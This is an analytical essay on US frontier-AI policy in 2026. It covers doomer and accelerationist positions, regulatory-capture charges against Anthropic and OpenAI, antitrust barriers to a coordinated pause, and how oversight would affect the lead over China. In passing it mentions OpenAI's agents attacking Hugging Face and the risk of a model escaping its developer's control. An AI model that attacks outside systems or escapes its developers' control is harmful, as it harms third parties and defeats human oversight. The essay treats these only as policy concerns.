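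Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. His examples include better ventilation and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that can be mathematically proven secure, and tools that let social network users correct false posts. He argued that if defence is easy, people can be safe without giving a central authority power over everyone. This appeals to people who fear both runaway AI and the government that would police it.

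The defences d/acc favours, such as vaccines and secure software, help only if they arrive before the attack, and it is hard to imagine any filter or patch that would protect people from a hostile superintelligence. Buterin recognised this, and in January 2025 he proposed liability as a first step and, in case that failed, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He calls himself an accelerationist, but this second proposal goes further than what most people whom accelerationists call doomers have asked for. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. Each approval would cover all of the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to shut down one rival.

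### Rules that the companies do not write

Some critics accept that AI needs strict rules but object to the people proposing them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to a system that relies on sincerity. He asks who would pay the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside the companies. If they earn far less than the company's own staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He would rather see the Federal Trade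 Commission enforce the law aggressively.

His view has support among people who disagree on much else. In a letter dated 16 September 2026 and published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Consumer advocates and people who expect AI to cause human extinction can agree on this because both think the companies have broken the public's trust.

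### Two questions

The labels combine a forecast with a policy. A doomer supposedly expects disaster and wants the government to prevent it, while an accelerationist expects no disaster and wants the government not to intervene. The table lists forecasts and policies separately. The people in it do not all define catastrophe the same way, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Person or group | How likely is a catastrophe? | Should the government be able to block a model? | Basis |
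|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence | Yes, and it should halt all frontier development | Their 2025 book |
| Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Yes, at training or release | Remarks at an Axios event in 2025; *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his follow-up essay of November 2026 |
| Bannon | A serious risk; no figure | Yes | Shepard and Birnbaum; Axios |
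| Hawley | A serious risk; no figure | For now, only if the developer avoids testing | Solender; the Senate bill |
| Altman in 2025 | Serious enough to rank with nuclear war | No, prior approval would be "disastrous" | The 2023 extinction statement; his 2025 testimony |
| Buterin | About 10% | Not one model, but the world should be able to pause them all | His 2023 estimate; his January 2025 essay |
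| AI Now Institute | No figure; the subject distracts from present harms | Yes, companies should have to prove their systems harmless | AI Now Institute; its 2023 "Zero Trust" framework |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Too speculative to estimate | No | Their 2025 essay |
| Andreessen | None; the idea is a "category error" | No | Hausenloy; his June 2023 essay |

"Doomer" suits the first row and "accelerationist" the last. Neither word fits Altman, who in 2025 saw great danger in AI but opposed licensing, or AI Now, which wants strict control but has little interest in extinction risk. Amodei's answers look like a doomer's, but he also expects AI to cure most major diseases. Elon Musk, who runs a frontier company, has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10–20%.

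These combinations are consistent because the forecast is only one part of the decision. A power to block models is worth having if

p × r × H + B > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the power would remove, H is the harm a catastrophe would do, B is the value of preventing everyday harms, and C is the cost, including delayed benefits and abuse of the power. AI Now can support the power because of B, even if p is tiny. Someone with a high p can oppose it because they think r is small, for instance if foreign developers would carry on regardless. Narayanan and Kapoor think r could be negative, since restrictions might make society more fragile.

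### When there is a vote

There is still a good argument for keeping the two-sided picture, because legislators have to vote yes or no and the count doesn't record their reasons. On a bill requiring government approval for frontier models, Bannon, Frazier and Yudkowsky would probably be on one side, and Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor on the other.

But the sides change with the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor would join the supporters of a bill that only required companies to report accidents. Bannon would back a bill that tightened controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which Hausenloy counts as accelerationist, would oppose it.

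Most bills also contain more than one rule. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The signatories of the September letter wanted binding federal standards but wanted states to remain free to go further.

Suppose that 35 senators want the government to have the power to block AI models but oppose overriding state laws, 35 want the reverse, and 30 want both. Each measure alone would get 65 votes, more than the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. A bill combining them would get only 30 if senators reject any bill containing a measure they oppose. Someone drafting a bill could not predict that result from a count of doomers and accelerationists.

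## Is the call for rules an attempt at regulatory capture?

Some of the people asking Congress for binding rules run the companies that would have to obey them. David Sacks and others on the hands-off side think these companies want rules because a large company can afford rules that would cripple a small one. Some people on the safety-first side suspect the same companies of asking for rules too weak to constrain them. Economists have studied both kinds of self-interest for decades.

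### How an industry can gain from regulation

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes and fix prices. In return, the industry provides votes and campaign money. It tends to win out over the public because each firm gains a lot, while each consumer loses too little to notice. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, and states where railways were more exposed to competition from trucks tended to set lower limits.

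Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how rules that serve private interests win public support. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups didn't need to coordinate.

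Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were executives who would profit if the government protected them from startups and open-source software. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking reforms after 2008, which left the largest banks larger than before. Yandle's story explains how a law can pass, but it doesn't show that the law's sincere supporters are wrong.

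Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought people were too quick to claim capture. They wanted anyone making the charge to set out what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately to cause the move. By this standard, the fact that a company profits from a rule does not prove capture. They also described "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens or removes rules instead of using them to keep out competitors.

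### The charge and the companies' answers

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. Licensing lets a government control who enters a market, so critics soon accused OpenAI of wanting to keep out new competitors. Altman had also told the senators that new laws should not stop small companies, researchers and open-source developers from working on less capable models.

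The best-known exchange began in October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his "appropriate fear" of systems that nobody fully understands. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

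Dario Amodei answered in a company statement later that month. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, was written to exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is the better argument, because a rule could spare the startups that build on Anthropic's model and still hurt those that compete with Anthropic by training their own.

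The two men argued again in August 2026. Kahn reported that Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed this on the cost of computing. Sacks said that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while his own side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

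Sacks repeated the charge in September. He told the companies to slow down without the antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", Constantin reported. If they still insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in The Patriot Post by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, quotes the remark.

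Amodei published his plan for legislation on 30 November in an essay where he also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Within days, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits, and Sacks had called Amodei's plan regulatory capture (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

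### Who would pay

If the companies want rules to keep out competitors, the rules they support should cost small developers more, relative to their size, than large ones. Suppose a law requires audits, risk assessments and security measures that cost every company $20 million a year. Kahn reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. The table compares a company of that size with three smaller ones, first when the law covers everyone and then when it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

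| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $40 million | 50% | 0% |
| Growing developer | $400 million | 5% | 0% |
| Challenger just above the threshold | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Frontier company | $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Without the exemption, the small developer pays a share of its revenue more than 1,600 times as large as the frontier company's. The exemption spares the small developer that expense but does not help the challenger, which still pays over 100 times the frontier company's share and may be the competitor the frontier company fears most. Unless the law phased in the duties, a company would also owe $20 million as soon as it grew past the threshold.

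The cost of entering the market matters too. If training a frontier model costs $1 billion, a $20 million compliance bill adds 2%, which is unlikely to deter a new company. Kahn defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there must follow more federal rules than an AI company. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant is so much cheaper to open than a frontier company that the example is weak evidence of how many AI developers would survive.

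Sacks has a stronger case against thresholds based on computation. In October 2026 he criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. He wrote that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the computation used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

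The gap is smaller if the leading models use less computation than he thinks, but a rough calculation supports his point about startups. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 of them. At $2 an hour, the training run costs about $14 million, which many startups can raise. The price of computing also keeps falling, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or by adding a revenue test.

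Unlike an audit, a required wait between models sets back the company with the best model most and leaves a company a year behind free to catch up. An incumbent protecting its position would not ask for that, but it might ask for a rule that slowed every company by the same proportion, because the leader would stay in front. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei first proposed pacing. Karpf noted that it was beating OpenAI and preparing to go public. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure them, but members of a cartel would also want to slow down without losing their advantage.

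Open-weight models are the closest substitute for what Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Amodei's proposals to a drug approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. Rules on release could keep open-weight models off the market in a similar way, even if they applied equally to everyone. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can promise to watch for misuse, but someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so an open-weight model is more likely to fail the same test. That danger is real, but rules to address it would also benefit companies that sell closed models. Amodei told his critics in August that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

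### What the companies lobbied for

The companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their speeches.

| Proposal | What the companies did | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences, 2023 | Altman asked for them | A barrier to new competitors |
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI lobbied against treating general-purpose models as "high risk" | Fewer duties |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic criticised it, then gave it hedged support | For its opponents, no new duties |
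| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic supported it, with an exemption for smaller companies | No barrier to small competitors; perhaps a better reputation |
| Draft federal bill, 2026 | Anthropic wrote it and gave it to congressional offices | Limits on the government's power to block a model; fewer state laws |

Only Altman's 2023 proposal clearly fits Andreessen's account. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, and the AI Now Institute noted that Altman had moved from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a "minor safety provision" in fifteen months. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it put the burden on the largest developers, and a company that wanted to keep out small competitors had little reason to support it. OpenAI could therefore have opposed the bill and still wanted to keep competitors out. Its opposition does suggest that it preferred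 lighter rules when they would mainly bind OpenAI itself.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They were less concerned about barriers, the form of capture Andreessen describes. The channel they mentioned most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing what governments discuss. Interviews with 17 people cannot show how often capture happens.

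OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 shows how a company can set the agenda. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law the day after Trump signed his order on voluntary review, and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Officials were looking for a plan, and a company they might regulate gave them a complete one. Even if every proposal in it was sensible, OpenAI had chosen the starting point for the negotiation.

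Anthropic's draft bill is the hardest case for the company's defenders. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The word "imminent" could matter most, because officials might know that a model could help someone build a weapon but have no evidence that anyone was about to do so.

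Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and arguably made it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won, and feared that passing a weak bill would prevent a stronger one later. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as suddenly on the defensive.

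Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned proposals the company had published in June into legal language and left out some things it would like to see in law. He wrote that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is willing to accept. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic said it would revise the text. In November, Amodei asked for a broader power to block models, including during training.

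Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, while safety advocates thought it demanded too little of the largest ones. Both could be right, because a low threshold burdens startups and a narrow blocking power protects Anthropic. The draft is evidence of a company trying to influence regulation in its favour, but not of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since Congress had not passed it and policy had not changed.

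### Who pays the examiners

Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent", saying the evaluator was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson's column described some of the connections. Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and fund organisations that campaign on AI safety. The column needs some care as a source, because Erickson says Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of it, and it wrongly names Moskovitz as the leader of Anthropic's first large funding round, which Tallinn led.

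The connections are real, but they don't show that the financial interest came before the concern about AI risk. Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so their fears cannot have begun as a way to protect their shares in it. Owning those shares may still make it harder for them to change their minds.

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing. That addresses the charge of bribery, but an evaluator whose staff and donors share a company's outlook may still not ask the questions an outsider would. Harsh reports about OpenAI would not rule out this bias, because OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor. A better test is whether METR publishes findings that hurt Anthropic.

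Anthropic's draft bill would have made the problem worse. It let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that wrote a damaging report could still expect to lose the next year's contract. Congress could have a public agency assign evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to all frontier companies, so that no company chose its own.

### When one company can slow down alone

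Sacks's advice that the companies slow themselves down works in some situations and fails in others. In a hypothetical market worth 100, two companies that move at the same speed each earn 50. If only one races, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. A company therefore gains 40 by racing, whatever the other does.

Suppose also that each company that races causes expected harm of 60. The outcome depends on who bears it. In the middle column below, the two companies share the harm equally, so each loses 30 for every company that races. In the right-hand column, a company that races bears all the harm it causes.

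| What they do | Both companies share the harm | The company that races bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 |
| Only A races | A 60, B −20 | A 30, B 10 |
| Both race | A −10, B −10 | A −10, B −10 |

When the companies share the harm, a company that races earns an extra 40 and bears 30 of the harm it causes. Both therefore race and end up with −10 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had slowed down. If A slows down alone, it loses most of the market and still bears part of the harm B causes. When each company bears all of its own harm, racing earns it 40 but does it 60 in harm, so both slow down without needing each other's consent or the government's help.

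Sacks's position is therefore consistent if product liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, as he says it does. But liability works worst for catastrophes. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people outside the industry, so a company would bear a smaller share of it than in the middle column and have a stronger reason to race.

A company can also slow down alone if it has little to lose, as can happen when a pause is short, when customers value caution, or when the company is far ahead. If racing would win it only 70 of the market instead of 90, the company would gain 20 by racing and lose 30 even when the companies share the harm, so slowing down is the better choice. Kahn reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold afterwards. Anthropic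 has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

These examples partly support Sacks. The leading companies can slow down for weeks without permission, and one with a long lead could probably do so for months. But the examples do not show that a company could slow down alone for the year or two that Amodei thinks safety research may need.

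### What antitrust law forbids

Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them.

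In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explained why an agreement to pause could fall into the forbidden group. Companies that promise one another not to develop or release products are limiting output. A pause also works best if the companies make firm commitments, check on one another and punish cheating, but each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

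A company might argue that it agreed to pause for safety, but courts may not accept this defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society said that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thought a judge might be more sympathetic if the danger was a catastrophe, but a company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused.

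The law treats different ways of slowing down differently:

- A company may slow down alone, for any reason.
- Companies may slow down at the same time if each decides for itself.
- Companies may campaign together for a law that slows them all. The Supreme Court protected joint lobbying in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers.
- Companies that promise one another to slow down risk breaking the law.
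- Companies may obey a law that requires each of them to slow down, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Vanderpool, they said the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through their public statements on 12 September. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs quoted Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, similar behavior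 among competitors does not by itself prove one.

Whatever the merits of the lawsuit, it shows that the legal problem Amodei raised is real. But it doesn't follow that Congress should suspend antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) supports safety talks but calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". A broad waiver would let executives discuss how fast each company should move, with nobody representing their customers, and they could use the same meetings to discuss prices.

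*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) described narrower options. A federal law already gives joint research some protection, but it doesn't cover agreements to limit output. Congress could extend that protection to pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are subject to review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also say which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable. They withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on cooperation between companies in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, told them to consider whether cooperation was likely to reduce output, coordinate prices, shut out competitors or suppress innovation. Sharing the results of safety tests could pass that test, but a pause is harder to defend because it deliberately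 reduces output.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders companies to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Amodei's November plan relies on such a law. This answers most of the complaint about a cartel, because the government would set the limits. Sacks rejected it as regulatory capture. He has now objected to both an agreement among the companies and a law that would replace it, so his position depends on each company being willing to slow down alone.

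### Motive and merit

A rule can be right even if it makes money for the company that asks for it. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them. It was developing substitutes, and restrictions on CFCs would help create a market for these. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol the next year were still right to restrict CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. Airline regulation had a worse result. According to Erickson's column, the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Congress eventually deregulated fares and routes, and fares fell.

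The two cases differ in whether the rule solved a real problem at a reasonable cost. Scientists with no financial stake in DuPont could measure the damage to the ozone layer, whereas the airlines had no comparable evidence that passengers needed protection from new competitors. A power to block AI models should pass the same test. Capture can make it fail by keeping out competitors, which costs the public more, or by letting companies weaken the rule, so that it prevents less harm.

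Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check the facts, such as when a company warns about its own unreleased model. It makes sense to give such a warning less weight if it would help the company's sales and more if it would hurt them. Amodei has asked for a law that could stop Anthropic's own training runs, which could cost the company billions. Anthropic's argument needs more scrutiny when the company circulates a bill that limits the government's power to block its models. Outside tests reduce the need to judge companies' motives, which is a reason to require them even if those motives are bad.

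### Companies that gain from having no rules

Nvidia earned almost nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres in its 2025 financial year, so Jensen Huang's company would lose sales if AI developers slowed down. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so it would gain from lower compliance costs. If a financial interest discredits Amodei's argument for rules, it also discredits Huang's and Andreessen's arguments against them.

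Sacks is an investor too. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI, under ethics waivers from the White House, while advising Trump on AI. He denied any conflict of interest. His argument about startups could still be right despite his investments, just as Amodei's argument about danger could be right despite Anthropic's revenue.

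Carpenter and Moss's test is in some ways easier to apply to the hands-off side, because that side has won more. Investors and executives acted deliberately when they talked Trump out of a formal review of new models in May 2026, and policy moved in the direction they wanted. By contrast, Anthropic had not persuaded Congress to pass any rule on frontier models.

Whether the May decision was corrosive capture depends on whether the public interest required the review, which is the remaining part of the test. People who thought the review would have caught dangerous models will say the decision was corrosive capture, while those who thought it would only have caused delay will say the investors gave Trump good advice. The latter would need to defend their view with evidence about the review itself.

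## Would oversight cost the United States its lead over China?

In May 2026, David Sacks and industry leaders called a 90-day review of new models an eternity. A delay that long matters most if a rival is close behind. President Trump had China in mind when he rejected a slowdown in September. Garekar reported that he said America was leading in AI and "frankly I want to keep it that way".

The race argument depends on three premises: the American lead is short, outside checks would use up much of it, and the leading country will gain an advantage that others cannot overcome later. Someone who accepts all three can think a safety check is worthwhile in itself and still oppose it.

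### How far behind China is

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the day a public closed model first matched its score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The gap on that date was 52 days.

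China is further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index, between two OpenAI models released in March and April. The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warned that some of the scores came from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests and found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

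All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. Chinese companies may have private models too. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between the best models on each side, which is the one that matters most for national security.

Test scores can also make a follower look closer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

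Scores also don't measure how many people a country's models can serve. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity.

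The lead is therefore short, as the race argument assumes, though 93 days probably understates it.

### What a check would cost

A 90-day review would shrink a 93-day US lead in the models customers can buy to three days. It would not reduce the US lead in what its companies can build if they keep working on their next models during the review.

Oversight would reduce the lead much more if work on the next model had to stop. The table shows how long different checks would delay the release of a fourth new model, and how much would remain of a lead of 93 days, Raschka's figure, or 195 days, the middle of Epoch's range for cybersecurity. A minus sign means China would be ahead. The last two rows apply the wait Dario Amodei has proposed between generations to the earlier example, in which each model halves the time needed to build the next.

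| Check on each model | Delay to the fourth model | Left of a 93-day lead | Left of a 195-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day review, work continues | 14 days | 79 | 181 |
| 14-day review, work stops | 56 days | 37 | 139 |
| 90-day review, work continues | 90 days | 3 | 105 |
| 90-day review, work stops | 360 days | −267 | −165 |
| 60-day wait, work continues with older models | 75 days | 18 | 120 |
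| 90-day wait, work continues with older models | 105 days | −12 | 90 |

A two-week review would leave the United States ahead in every case. A 90-day review that stopped work would put China ahead by either measure of the US lead, so people who call that kind of review dangerous are right. If work continued during the 90 days, the United States would stay just ahead by the shorter measure and well ahead by the longer one.

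The delay is also shorter if evaluators work at the same time as the company's own testers. If a company would have spent 30 days on testing anyway, a 90-day review that starts on the same day adds only 60 days.

These figures assume that China continues at full speed. If it slowed as much as the United States, the lead would not change. If it slowed half as much, a 90-day wait would leave the United States with about 40 days of its 93-day lead instead of putting China ahead.

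Chinese companies might slow down a little even without an agreement, because they learn from American models. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. A rival cannot train on a model's output while a review keeps the model from the public, so some of the delay would carry over to Chinese companies, though nobody knows how much.

### Whether the leader stays ahead

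So far, leads in AI have not lasted. According to SemiAnalysis, open-weight models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 and with GPT-4o that December, seven months after its release. If this pattern continues, a country that falls three months behind can catch up.

Recursive self-improvement could change that. In the earlier example, with models that take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build, an American company finishes its fourth model on day 225. A Chinese company on the same schedule, but 93 days behind, has finished only one by then. The gap is still 93 days, but it now amounts to three generations of models. If the newest model could disable a rival's computer systems, the leader might stay ahead permanently.

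This is the best case for the race argument, but a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI it cannot control. The argument for speed therefore holds only if the leader can stay in control without taking extra time, which the safety-first side disputes.

Countries also compete for customers, so a delay could do lasting damage even if AI systems don't improve themselves. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, Asia Times reported. Chinese models can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that one of its simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. A government or business that builds its systems around a cheap Chinese model may not switch when a better American one arrives. But these customers may care more about price and being able to download a model than about a few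 weeks' difference in release dates.

### What China says and does

Since August 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion. These rules mostly concern political content, so they are not a model for American safety law, but they have not kept Chinese companies from coming within months of the frontier.

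Chinese developers' safeguards against dangerous uses vary widely. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the model's parameters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

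The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both published accounts containing the same two commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's version uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

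The further agreements that American officials described after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November are known from spoken accounts. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

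China's written account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), presents human control of AI as something Xi called for, not something he and Trump agreed on. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The record was clearer in November 2024, when the White House put in writing that Biden and Xi agreed humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

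Xi's calls for caution are weak evidence that China would slow down. A country that is behind has good reason to favour rules that hold back the one ahead. Neither of the written commitments limits what anyone may build or provides for inspections.

### Selling chips to China

If the lead is too short to allow time for safety work, one answer is to lengthen it. Amodei has argued since January 2025 for strict controls on AI chip exports to China, and Moonshot's troubles in July suggest that limited computing power constrains Chinese companies.

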